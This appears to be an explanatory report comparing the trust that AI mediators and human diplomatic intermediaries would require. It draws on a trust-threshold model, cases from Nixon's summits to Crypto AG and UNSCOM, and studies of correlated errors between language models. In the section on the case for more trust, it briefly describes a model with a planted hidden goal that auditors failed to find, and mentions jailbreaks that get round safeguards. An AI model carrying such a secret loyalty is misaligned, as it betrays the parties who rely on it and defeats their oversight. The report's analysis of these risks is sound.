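# Does AI mediation demand more trust than human diplomats and intermediaries?

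## What an intermediary does and what it means to trust one

Rival states often deal with each other through an intermediary, or third party. An interpreter puts one leader's words into the other's language, a neutral government passes notes between capitals that have closed their embassies, and a United Nations envoy drafts a ceasefire that neither army would accept from the other. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do parts of this work. That could lead to AI mediators, systems that both rivals rely on to carry, interpret, propose or judge terms between them. Whether such a system would need more trust than a human in the same role depends on which job it does and on what a government commits itself to when it trusts someone.

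For now, most proposals give AI a more limited role. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the Doha Forum held a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts. Drawing on it, Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds argue in *AI and the Future of Mediation* that AI is most credible as an aid in a process the human mediator controls, where it can sort information, translate, explore scenarios and monitor an agreement after signature. The rivals then still trust a person, who answers for the software's mistakes. There is also little difficulty when each side brings its own AI adviser, since neither has to rely on the other's. The difficult case is when two sides that suspect each other must both rely on a single system from one supplier (the company or state that trains and runs it).

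### The technology in brief

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. During training, an algorithm works through an enormous number of examples and repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A prompt is the text the model receives when someone uses it, which can include standing instructions from the supplier that the user never sees.

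The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, explains that a model learns its behaviour from data rather than from hand-written instructions, so a suspicious government would have no rulebook to read. The report also distinguishes a model from the system around it. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with content filters, web access and a chat interface. A party that had managed to satisfy itself about the weights would still have to examine the rest of the system. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the report, so many states would have to use or adapt an AI mediator built by someone else.

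### Six roles, in rough order of exposure

A party's exposure is what it would lose if the intermediary failed or betrayed it. Interpreters usually create the least exposure. A mistranslation can soften a threat or turn a question into a concession, and an indiscreet interpreter can leak what the leaders said. But both sides are in the room and can ask again, and anyone on the delegation who knows the other language can object immediately. The AI counterpart of an interpreter is machine translation.

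The next kind of intermediary carries messages between the parties, which diplomats call good offices. The United Nations *Handbook on the Peaceful Settlement of Disputes between States* (1992) describes how the third party usually meets each side informally, finds out its position and passes it to the other. Where direct contact has broken down, this may be the only channel left, and a party then has no other source against which to check what it hears. The party remains free to act as it chooses, because the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, early treaties on the peaceful settlement of disputes, gave the results of good offices only the status of advice. An AI system in this role would draft and relay messages, putting one government's position into a form fit for the other and condensing the reply. Much of the risk lies in the condensing, because a reader who has only the summary cannot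 tell what it leaves out.

A facilitator runs the talks by setting the agenda and the order of business and keeping a list of points on which the sides already agree. According to the United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012), mediators usually have considerable freedom to make proposals about procedure, while their freedom to make proposals on substance varies and can change over time. Parties seem more willing to give up control over procedure, though whoever writes the agenda can keep an issue from getting much attention. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, by the research group Forethought, describes an AI facilitator that privately interviews between 3 and 300 people, maps where they agree and disagree, and proposes draft statements until one finds broad support. Forethought considers this fairly feasible with existing models.

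The parties are far more exposed when the intermediary is a mediator. A mediator helps them reach terms and may propose some, but cannot impose them. To find terms both would accept, the mediator needs to know what each would settle for, which is usually a party's most valuable secret. Suppose a state publicly demands 60 percent of a disputed river's water and tells the mediator in confidence that it could live with 40. If the rival learns that figure, it has no reason to offer more. The mediator's role can also grow during the talks. According to the United Nations handbook, a moderator in the 1962 West New Guinea talks was supposed to help draft an agenda but came to think that only working out the agreement itself would be enough.

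Forethought's AI counterpart would receive private information from both sides without leaking it, search for deals that all parties would think well of, and propose them. Forethought acknowledges that, by known impossibility theorems, a party will sometimes gain by misleading even a perfectly neutral mediator, unless the design gives up many good deals. It also judges that the security needed for high-stakes talks is not yet available.

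A monitor judges whether the parties are keeping an agreement they have already made. Both sides take a risk. The inspected state opens its sites or files, while the other state relaxes its precautions if the monitor reports no violations. A false report may harm the other state far more than a bad proposal, which it could have refused. How much weight the report carries depends partly on the law that governs it. The closest equivalent to a monitor in the United Nations handbook is the commission of inquiry. Under the 1907 Hague Convention, its report only states the facts and the parties are free to decide how to respond, but one procedure under the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea makes the findings conclusive unless the parties agree otherwise.

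AI could do some of this work from a distance. *An Algorithm for Peace?*, a commentary from the Heinrich Böll Foundation, lists automated analysis of satellite images among the uses of AI in mediation. Forethought describes an AI auditor that two organisations would hire together. It would examine all of one side's data, report to both sides on the agreed questions and on how good its access had been, and then delete the data. Forethought ranks this among the technically harder items on its list because the useful versions may need very high reliability.

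Among intermediaries, an arbitrator has the most power over the outcome. The parties agree beforehand to accept the decision as binding, so they can refuse only before they know what it will be. States protect themselves by choosing the arbitrators, and some treaties exclude disputes over territorial integrity or military activities from arbitration. Commercial parties already use AI in this role to a limited extent. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international division announced that an AI arbitrator was available for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone (AAA-ICDR, 2025). Both parties must opt in. They check the system's summary of their submissions, and a human arbitrator then revises the AI's draft award where necessary and authorises it, so a person still makes the binding decision. By May 2026, the system still handled only a narrow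 set of cases, according to the law firm KJK's *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator* (2026).

The order is only a rule of thumb. Two leaders alone with an interpreter in a nuclear crisis may be more exposed than parties who have an arbitrator divide up a fishing quota. A single AI system could also translate the messages, draft the terms and later judge compliance, which would expose the parties to the combined risks of all three roles.

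### Trust as a bet

A party that uses any of these intermediaries accepts the risk of being harmed by someone else's conduct. This report uses "trust" to mean that act, whatever feelings go with it. A government that dislikes a mediator still trusts it in this sense if it reveals the minimum terms it would really accept.

The American sociologist Coleman (1982), in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, reached this view from everyday cases. In one, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned Hambros, a London merchant bank, needing £200,000 within half an hour because a yard in Amsterdam would not release his ship without the cash. The manager arranged the payment in minutes and signed nothing. Hambros stood to gain interest and future business or lose £200,000, and it did not know whether the owner would repay. Coleman observed that a person deciding whether to place a bet faces the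 same quantities.

The resulting rule is best known from Coleman's later book, *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990). Let G be what a party gains if the intermediary is faithful, L what it loses if the intermediary is not, and p the probability of faithful service. The bet is worth taking when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

p × G > (1 − p) × L

Rearranging gives:

p > L / (L + G)

The right-hand side is the trust threshold, the lowest probability of faithful service at which using the intermediary is worth the risk. If a party would gain 10 units from a successful mediation and lose 90 from betrayal, the threshold is 90/100, and the party should go ahead only if it puts the chance of faithful service above 0.9. The threshold falls to 0.5 if the loss is only 10, and rises to 0.99 if the loss is 990. A larger gain lowers the threshold. A state that expects a war unless the talks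 succeed has a very large G, so it can sensibly use an intermediary about which it has serious doubts.

An intermediary that clears the threshold is better than none, but the alternative to an AI mediator is often a human one, which may be better still. Take a human mediator whom a party considers 80 percent likely to be faithful, with a gain of 10 if the mediator is faithful and a loss of 10 if not. The expected value is 8 minus 2, or 6. Now take an AI mediator with the same gain but a loss of 90, perhaps because it would see far more of the party's files. Its threshold is 0.9, but the party should prefer it to the human only if its probability of being faithful is above 0.96. At 0.95, the AI is much more reliable than the human, but its expected value is only 5.

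Coleman's rule assumes a party that is indifferent to risk, but a government facing a ruinous loss will reasonably want p to exceed the threshold by some margin. The economist Harvey James's *On the Reliability of Trusting* (2001) adds that the rule doesn't explain where p comes from and treats walking away as the only alternative to trust. In practice, a party can also pay for monitoring. In James's model, an employer either trusts a worker or pays to check the work, and checking makes honest work more likely. Rivals do something similar when they bring a second interpreter. No foreign ministry has reliable figures for G, L or p, so the rule is more useful for sorting arguments about AI mediation than for settling them by calculation.

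### Threshold and assurance

The claim that an AI mediator needs more trust can mean that its threshold is higher, because a betrayal would do more damage, or that assurance is weaker. Assurance is the evidence a party has that the intermediary clears the threshold, and a government may know much less about what an AI model will do than about what an experienced Swiss diplomat will do. People arguing about AI mediators tend to conflate the two claims, although the remedies differ. A party can lower the threshold by staking less, and can improve assurance by finding out more, which Coleman described as gathering information until the estimate of p is well clear of the point of indifference.

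The two are linked because a higher threshold takes more evidence to establish. If a party tests an intermediary in independent rehearsals and never catches a failure, it needs 5 rehearsals to be 95 percent confident that the intermediary is faithful more than half the time. It needs 29 for a threshold of 0.9 and 299 for 0.99. Few human mediators have handled 299 comparable disputes, while an AI system could rehearse that many in a day. But these figures hold only if the rehearsals resemble real disputes, and an intermediary that behaved well until the stakes were high would pass them all.

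Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, defines assurance more precisely for AI systems. The user first writes a contract that specifies the tasks, the kind of material on which the system will perform them, and a test for success or failure. Trustworthiness is the probability that the system will meet that contract, given all the available evidence about its behaviour. The user can measure this probability with plenty of samples of the real job, but otherwise has to infer it from how the system behaves on other tasks. Rival states mostly have to rely on inference, whether they appoint an AI or a human, because nobody has a stock of past crises between the same two governments over the same issue.

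Shen also separates trust in an AI system from trust in whoever deploys it, whose interests may conflict with the user's. A state that accepts an AI mediator from a foreign supplier needs to trust both the system and the supplier. Good test results for the system provide little assurance if the supplier can change the weights or the hidden part of the prompt just before the talks.

The discussion so far covers one party's decision, but mediation requires both parties to agree. A United Nations legal adviser said in a speech that no state has to use mediation unless it has agreed to (United Nations, 2018). Consent can also lapse, according to the United Nations guidance, so each rival's trust in the intermediary must stay above its own threshold for as long as the talks last. Suppose both put the chance of faithful service at 0.8. The first would lose 10 from a betrayal and has a threshold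 of 0.5, so it accepts. The second would lose 90 and has a threshold of 0.9, so it refuses. Mediation can then go ahead only if someone raises the second state's estimate above 0.9 or cuts its possible loss below 40.

The two estimates also need not agree, because each state fears that the system secretly favours the other. Some evidence, such as a record of sound translations in each direction, reassures both. Other evidence makes their estimates diverge. If the supplier turns out to be a company from the first state, that state's confidence may well go up, and the second's will go down.

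## How rivals limit what they stake on human intermediaries

Governments usually go ahead with an intermediary they don't fully trust, but narrow its job so that a failure would do them less harm. Washington, Moscow and Tehran have all done this with interpreters and neutral states. Most of these precautions only help a party that notices the betrayal, as two cases of long-running espionage showed.

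### Interpreters

At a summit, each leader normally brings an interpreter. By convention, each interpreter translates their own leader's words while the other listens for mistakes, so each delegation relies on the other's interpreter for part of the conversation. Interpreters also help make the official record, which a government will need if the two sides later disagree about what a leader promised. Dimitry Zarechnak, who interpreted for Reagan and Clinton, told NPR that a few American officials had gone without their own interpreter, but he knew of no president between Nixon and Trump who had done so (KPBS, 2017).

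In Moscow in May 1972, President Nixon followed the convention only in part. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the State Department's published record, lists an American interpreter, Krimer, for the first full session. But at a meeting between Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, the only interpreter was Viktor Sukhodrev, who worked for the Soviet side, according to Fox News' *Soviet interpreter Viktor Sukhodrev, the English voice of Kremlin leaders, dies*. Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger had accepted the same arrangement when he met Brezhnev to prepare the summit. The office's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that meeting names Sukhodrev as interpreter and notetaker, although two American aides also attended.

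Nixon wrote in his memoirs that Sukhodrev was a superb linguist and that Brezhnev would speak more freely with only one other person present. He may also have preferred Sukhodrev because he feared leaks from his own officials. An American interpreter would normally have come from the State Department, which Nixon's White House generally shut out of important decisions, according to the Office of the Historian. The Soviet interpreter was safer in one respect, since he could tell Brezhnev only what Brezhnev was about to hear anyway.

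Nixon did risk an inaccurate translation and record. But he did not risk the agreements, which teams from both countries negotiated in writing and in both languages, so a slanted translation in the private conversation could mislead him but could not bind the United States. The two leaders signed their arms control agreements that week, and no evidence has emerged that Sukhodrev distorted what either man said. However, Washington had no American interpreter's notes of the private conversation.

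Nixon had done something similar in Beijing three months earlier. In ADST's *The Interpreter Who Said No to President Nixon* (2013), an oral history, the State Department interpreter Chas Freeman recalls waiting in a villa while Nixon went to see Mao Zedong without anyone from the department. Zarechnak remembered that the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, also once asked him to interpret with no Soviet interpreter present. Leaders sometimes seem to worry more about a colleague overhearing them than about a rival's employee mistranslating them.

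### Algeria and the hostage money

In November 1979, Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. Iran held 52 Americans for 444 days, and the United States froze billions of dollars of Iranian assets. By late 1980 each side wanted what the other had, but whichever moved first would give up its main leverage. Algeria became the intermediary. According to the Stimson Center's *Lessons Learned Covering the Iran Hostage Crisis*, Algeria's foreign minister and the head of its central bank worked separately with the two delegations. American and Iranian representatives also signed the resulting agreement separately, on 19 January 1981.

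The agreement, known as the Algiers Accords, relied on escrow, in which a third party holds property until a stated condition is met. The United States moved almost $8 billion of Iranian assets from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the overseas branches of American banks to the Bank of England. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1986) describes the account there as an escrow account in the name of the Algerian central bank. Under President Carter's order authorising the transfer (The American Presidency Project), the central bank would have the money paid out only after Algeria's government certified that all 52 hostages had safely left Iran.

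The accords also let either country end its commitments on 72 hours' notice at any time before Algeria issued the certificate, according to Trans-Lex's text of the *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria*. If Iran gave notice, or if an American notice ran out with the hostages still in Iran, the money would go back to New York.

The two governments therefore trusted Algeria with very little discretion. It had to report one fact, that an aircraft had departed, and much of the world was watching for that departure. The Bank of England held the cash, and Algeria could not change the conditions for release. Iran had to accept that a bank in a country allied to the United States held its money, but that bank could pay only on Algeria's instruction. The parties did not leave the arithmetic to Algeria either. Time's *Hostage Breakthrough* reported that when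 Iranian negotiators and American banks disagreed over loans and interest, twelve of the bank representatives and officials working on the problem flew to Algiers to advise the American delegation and the Algerians.

On 20 January 1981 an Air Algérie plane carrying the 52 hostages landed in Algiers. Chikhaoui (2021) describes Algeria's role in *40 Years Later*. Iran received about $2.9 billion immediately, and most of the remaining money went to repay or secure its bank debts. The two countries later used escrow again. A Dutch treaty text published by Overheid.nl provides for a security account, also in the Algerian central bank's name as escrow agent, from which successful American claimants against Iran could collect.

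### The Swiss channel

Algeria's task lasted a few months, but Switzerland has represented the United States in Iran since 21 May 1980, according to the Swiss foreign ministry's page *Embassy of Switzerland*. A state in this role, called a protecting power, takes over some consular and diplomatic work for a country that has broken off relations. Much of the job is routine. Swiss Review reported that the section in Tehran supported around 10,000 American and dual citizens.

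The Swiss also carry messages. In Swissinfo's *How ‘messenger’ Switzerland deals with the US and Iran*, Philippe Welti, a former Swiss ambassador to Iran, gave three conditions for doing this well: the channel has to work at any hour, it has to be completely confidential, and the messenger has to add nothing, since an oral message is easy to alter. Laurent Goetschel, who directs the research institute Swisspeace, told Mavris in *‘Crown jewel’ or diplomatic relic?* that Switzerland is "essentially a postman" and that this is not mediation. Washington limits what it tells the Swiss accordingly. Swiss consular officials said they had no advance warning of the US and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026.

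In January 2020, after an American strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, the channel worked much as Welti describes. The White House sent an encrypted fax to a sealed room in the Swiss embassy in Tehran, and the ambassador hand-delivered it to the Iranian foreign minister within hours, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in The Times of Israel's *Swiss back channel helped defuse US-Iran tensions after Soleimani strike*. Encryption protected the message on its way to the embassy, and the ambassador had no authority to negotiate over it.

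Mediation went much less smoothly in 2003, when the Swiss ambassador, Tim Guldimann, faxed Washington a plain sheet of paper setting out terms for a "grand bargain" between the United States and Iran, covering issues that included Iran's nuclear programme and its support for armed groups. In FRONTLINE's *The "Grand Bargain" Fax*, Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, recalls that the ambassador was so keen on better relations that officials wondered where the Iranian message ended and the Swiss one began. American officials were also talking face to face with senior Iranian intelligence officers, and what they heard did not match the fax, so they gave it little weight. According to press reports collected by the blog Arms Control Wonk (2006), an official later claimed that Washington had rebuked the Swiss foreign ministry for overstepping its mandate.

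People still disagree about whether the check gave the right answer. Gary Sick, a former White House aide, told FRONTLINE that people who drafted the proposal had shown it to all of Iran's key leaders for approval. Hossein Shariatmadari, editor of a hardline Iranian newspaper, was certain that the Supreme Leader had not approved it and suspected the ambassador of writing it. Patrick Clawson of the Washington Institute pointed out that Tehran could disavow the Iranian diplomat behind the fax. That would have protected Iran's leaders if the offer leaked, but it also gave Washington less reason to believe the offer. If Sick is right, the second channel led the Americans to discard a genuine message. That may not have mattered much, since Flynt Leverett, then on the National Security Council staff, says the vice president and the defence secretary opposed such a deal anyway.

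Rivals can dispute the timing of messages even when an intermediary's role is narrow. Iran says it gave 72 hours' notice of its attack on Israel in April 2024, while Washington says it heard through the Swiss only after the strikes had begun, according to Swissinfo's *Iran-Israel tensions*.

### Qatar and Pakistan

A state that hosts talks also takes responsibility for the negotiators' physical safety. On 9 September 2025, Israel bombed a building in Doha, Qatar, where Hamas leaders were meeting to discuss an American ceasefire proposal for Gaza. Israel itself was relying on Qatar to mediate with Hamas. Hamas's negotiators had little protection beyond the expectation that Israel would not bomb a close American partner with a large US air base. The strike killed five members of Hamas and a Qatari security officer, though Hamas said its senior negotiators survived. The White House said it had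 told Qatar about the attack, but Qatar's foreign ministry said the call came when the explosions could already be heard.

Qatar had not betrayed anyone, so the p in Coleman's condition has to cover an intermediary's ability to do its job as well as its loyalty. Hamas and Israel still went back to using Qatar. Israel's prime minister apologised to his Qatari counterpart on 29 September, President Trump issued an order promising to defend Qatar, and a ceasefire took effect on 10 October.

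Qatar was struck again in 2026, this time by Iran, after the American and Israeli attack of 28 February. Qatar said it would not mediate while Iranian strikes continued, and Pakistan became the main intermediary between Washington and Tehran. Neither government had obvious reason to trust Pakistan completely. In *Switzerland’s former ambassador to Iran*, Welti (April 2026) recalled that Pakistan had bombed Iranian territory in January 2024, killing at least nine people, and had helped the Afghan Taliban against American troops. Welti had reason to stress these events because he was arguing for a larger Swiss role, but the events themselves would make any government cautious.

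The United States and Iran communicated through several routes during their talks, so an intermediary that altered a message would have run some risk of a second route exposing it. The best account of how the talks worked is the Associated Press report *Mediators worked through threats and strikes to broker the US-Iran deal* (Ahmed, Sewell and colleagues, 2026). It describes how Pakistan's team relayed messages over a secure system, and a Pakistani official said staff had been told a leak could bring a life sentence. Pakistan's army chief also had a direct line to Trump, and Egypt's intelligence chief opened a line to the head of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. American and Iranian representatives met in Islamabad in April, and from mid-May Qatari officials travelled to Tehran at the request of both sides. In early June, Pakistan's interior minister went to Tehran with a message for the Supreme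 Leader, who was in hiding. The Swiss channel also stayed open after Switzerland closed its embassy in Tehran on 11 March and its last six staff left the country, as SpaceWar reported. The AP's sources were anonymous and mostly from the mediating side, so they may have made the process sound more orderly than it was.

The memorandum signed on 17 June also limited what each side gave up at once. Under the text in Reuters' *US releases full text of US-Iran MOU* (2026), the United States would end its naval blockade within 30 days, letting ships through in proportion to the traffic Iran restored in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran promised free passage for only 60 days. American forces would leave the area within 30 days of a final deal, and the schedule for ending sanctions would also wait for that deal. Pakistan's prime minister signed the memorandum as an intermediary, according to Daily The Patriot's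 *US-Iran deal* (2026). AFP's *Iran, US agree roadmap to final deal within 60 days* (2026) reported that days later the two countries set up a joint cell to keep the ceasefire from breaking down.

The talks had produced no final deal by 1 December and had been at an impasse for months, according to Naharnet's *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks* (2026). Iran was again trying to control the strait, and the United States was again blockading Iranian ports. The breakdown appears to have come from the rivals' quarrel over the strait, not from the mediators. Because the terms were staged, each side could still take back much of what it had conceded.

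### Two betrayals that lasted for years

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that made machines for encrypting and decrypting messages. Every government that used them depended on the company for secrecy, much as two rivals would depend on the supplier of an AI mediator, although Crypto AG did not carry proposals between governments. In *The Intelligence Coup of the Century* (2020), Greg Miller of the Washington Post used internal intelligence histories to show that the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970 for $5.75 million. They rigged the machines so that their codebreakers could read the messages. More than 120 countries were customers over the years, many of them partly because Switzerland was neutral.

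Customers could inspect the machines, and some became suspicious. After the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina concluded that its equipment had exposed its messages. A company representative blamed an outdated voice scrambler and assured the Argentines that the main product was unbreakable, and they kept buying. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months, but he knew nothing about the real owners. The Baltimore Sun reported in 1995 that American intelligence had rigged the machines, but some governments remained customers. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept its share until 2018. Proof of the ownership became public in February 2020, almost fifty years after the purchase. Later that year, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Switzerland's intelligence service had known since 1993.

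The customers unknowingly revealed their negotiating positions, sometimes to the mediating state. During the 1978 Camp David talks, which the United States mediated between Egypt and Israel, American intelligence read President Sadat's messages to Cairo. In the hostage crisis, Iran and Algeria used Crypto machines. Bobby Ray Inman, a former director of the US National Security Agency, told Miller that when Carter asked how the Iranians were reacting to the latest messages, the agency could answer about 85 percent of the time. Iran had no protection for what it told its own negotiators comparable to the escrow account that protected its money.

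The United Nations Special Commission, or UNSCOM, failed in a different way. The Security Council created it in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq had lost the war and had little choice but to open its sites to inspectors, and it hoped for an end to sanctions in return. It did win some limits. Under an agreement of February 1998, diplomats had to accompany inspectors to eight presidential sites. Iraqi escorts followed the inspection teams elsewhere. But governments lent UNSCOM many of its experts and much of its equipment, and an escort could not tell by looking at the equipment what else it did.

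In *U.S. Spied on Iraqi Military Via U.N.* (1999), Barton Gellman of the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had hidden eavesdropping gear in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras. The gear intercepted Iraqi military communications that had nothing to do with banned weapons, and UNSCOM's leaders were not told. The operation ran for nearly three years, until the inspectors left in December 1998. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, but outsiders had good reason to discount the complaint because Iraq also had weapons programmes to hide.

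Iraq lost military secrets to a country that began a four-day bombing campaign against it within hours of the inspectors' departure. The other members of the Security Council lost the information that inspections had given them, because Iraq refused to let UNSCOM back. Inspectors did not return until November 2002, when they came from a new body whose staff were United Nations employees rather than experts on loan from governments.

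### What each device changes

Rivals in these cases use a few devices, which mostly reduce L, the loss from betrayal in Coleman's condition, p > L/(L + G).

| Device | Example | Effect on Coleman's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Own interpreter | Krimer at the full session in Moscow, 1972 | Lowers L, because a colleague can correct an error before anyone acts on it; may raise p, because the other interpreter knows someone is listening |
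| Parallel channels | Intelligence contacts in 2003; Egypt's line to Tehran in 2026 | Lowers L by exposing an altered message; improves the estimate of p |
| Escrow | Iranian assets at the Bank of England, 1981 | Lowers L, because the money goes back if the hostages stay |
| Small steps | Easing the blockade as shipping returned, 2026 | Lowers the L at stake at any one time; supplies evidence about p |
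| Recall | The 72 hours' notice in the Algiers Accords | Caps L by stopping further losses |
| Deniability | The plain-paper fax of 2003 | Lowers L if the message leaks or the rival rejects it; can also lower G |

Splitting a deal into small steps helps a party because it can stop after a betrayal. Suppose it would gain 10 from the whole deal and lose 90 from a betrayal, so its threshold is 0.9. If it splits the deal into ten equal steps, each with a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, the threshold for any single step is still 0.9. But suppose its only doubt is whether the intermediary is honest throughout or will cheat at the first opportunity. It now risks losing 9 instead of 90, while an honest intermediary still brings the full 10. The party can sensibly begin once it puts the chance of honesty above 9/19, or about 0.47. If the intermediary instead behaved well for nine steps and cheated on the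 tenth, the loss would cancel the party's earlier gains.

That calculation works only if a deal can be divided into similar parts, and many cannot. The United States wanted all the hostages freed together because a phased release could go wrong at the last minute. Escrow suits such a case better because it makes a single large exchange safer. Many small dealings before the large one can also build trust. The FDFA's *Switzerland's good offices* attributes a prisoner exchange between Iran and the United States partly to years of confidence-building work.

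These devices also have drawbacks. A second channel can discredit a true message, as may have happened in 2003, and every extra route adds people who might leak. Deniability makes an offer safer to send but harder to believe. Nixon gave up his own interpreter because he thought a smaller meeting would be more productive. In Coleman's terms, he accepted a larger potential loss (L) for a larger potential gain (G).

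Recall and small steps also work only if the party discovers that something has gone wrong. Suppose a party would gain 10 from a settlement and loses 2 a month if its intermediary leaks. If it discovers the leak after one month, the loss L is 2 and the threshold is about 0.17. If the leak runs for three years, roughly as long as the eavesdropping through UNSCOM, L is 72 and the threshold is about 0.88. Argentina could have stopped using Crypto machines at any time after 1982, but it believed the company's explanation. Algeria's certificate was much easier to check because it had to state only that 52 people had safely left Iran.

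## The case that an AI mediator needs more trust

The best arguments for this view come mostly from work on government offices, hiring or software security. Few were made with mediation in mind, but the concerns still apply to it. The four main concerns are that an AI system is opaque, can be manipulated, has no reputation or career to lose, and works at a scale no envoy could match.

*Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, raises concerns about opacity. It describes an experiment in which auditors who could only question a model failed to find a goal that researchers had planted in it. Models may also be open to manipulation. Anthropic, a leading supplier and the maker of Claude, acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that probably no company can yet make a model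 fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round its safeguards. Another concern is that an envoy who cheats may never work again, whereas a model has no career to lose, although its supplier might fear losing business. The Heinrich Böll Foundation comes closest to this argument. It describes mediation as a human activity that rests on personal relationships, and expects that mediators will have to take extra steps to establish trust in AI tools.

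The argument from scale goes back to the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who wrote about "algorithmic monoculture" in 2021. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result, many decision-makers can use the scoring rule that looks best to each of them and still be worse off together than if they had relied on noisier, independent judges, because they all make the same mistakes.

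### One model in many disputes

A human envoy can handle only a few disputes at a time. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system that can talk privately with every negotiator at once, quickly and cheaply, and notes that demand for mediation far exceeds the supply of human mediators. But every copy of a model has the same weights, so a model that tends to read a vague promise to withdraw troops as a firm one will probably do so in every ceasefire it handles.

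Suppose a state has ten disputes in mediation, each with a 5 percent chance that the mediator fails the state. If ten unrelated humans mediate, the chance that three or more fail is about 1 percent. If a single model mediates all ten, and its flaw shows up in either every dispute or none, the chance that all ten fail is 5 percent. The expected number of failures is one half in both cases, so a government that could consider each dispute separately would have no reason to prefer the humans.

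Few governments are in that position, because simultaneous failures can make each other worse. Suppose each settlement is a gain of 10 and each betrayal a loss of 10, which gives a trust threshold of 0.5. If ten betrayals at once cause a loss of 300 instead of 100, the threshold for relying on the same model in all ten disputes rises to 300/400, or 0.75.

The same model may also be advising the governments. In August 2025 the US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, signed agreements covering ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, and staff in Congress use much the same products for research and memos. An official might ask one of these models to check a mediator's draft without knowing that the mediator runs on it too. A second copy of a model is a much less useful check than a second interpreter at a summit, because two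 people seldom make the same mistake. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model carried about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. The group was right 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for a single copy working alone.

A widely used AI mediator would also be a more tempting target than a human envoy. Bribing an envoy compromises one negotiation, but a hostile intelligence service that secretly controlled the mediator could compromise many. There is a precedent in the CIA and the BND, which secretly bought the encryption company Crypto AG and gained access to the messages of many governments.

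### Do different models make different mistakes?

The obvious remedy is for each government to take advice from a different company's model. How much that helps depends on how often the models fail on different questions, which researchers have measured several times.

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. It covered 349 models on 12,032 questions and 71 models on another 14,042. In the smaller group of models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the larger group, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared errors more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies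 and had different designs. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9 percent of the time when both were wrong, although neither company had publicly described any link between them. A government that chose two suppliers for safety could therefore still get mostly the same errors from both.

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even independent models would agree on them more often than random choice predicts, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for this. It compares 38 models on ten sets of questions, using the other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. It also measures how similar two models' writing is by testing how well a compression program can shrink their texts together. On a scale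 where 0 is chance and 1 is the most agreement possible, the pairs with the most similar writing scored 0.17 and the least similar 0.09. The overlap is therefore smaller than the raw figures suggest, and a party can reduce it by choosing models that differ in more than their supplier.

Other researchers convert the overlap into a number of independent judges. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, they carry as much information as this many independent ones:

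k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, a task that resembles part of a mediator's work. The average correlation between the models was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more models like them could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

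People share mistakes too. Kohli lists human figures from 4.0 to 5.8 across three sets of questions, about twice those for the models. The comparison may favor people somewhat, because the correct answer was defined as the one most of 100 human readers chose.

The problem persists in newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, choose the better of two replies in 400 cases. Each was right more than 90 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They failed together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

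That correlation would badly weaken a government's second opinion. Suppose the mediator and the government's own adviser are each wrong in 8 percent of their judgements. If their errors were independent, the adviser would miss 8 of every 100 mistakes the mediator made, but at a correlation of 0.56 it would miss about 60.

Smaller models with downloadable weights did fail on different cases. When Hossain and colleagues added five of them to a panel of six leading models, the panel went from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, against 93.3 percent for the three leading models on their own. Most foreign ministries would probably pick the more accurate panel. They would then face the problem Kleinberg and Raghavan described, in which a choice that makes sense for each user leaves all of them exposed to the same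 errors.

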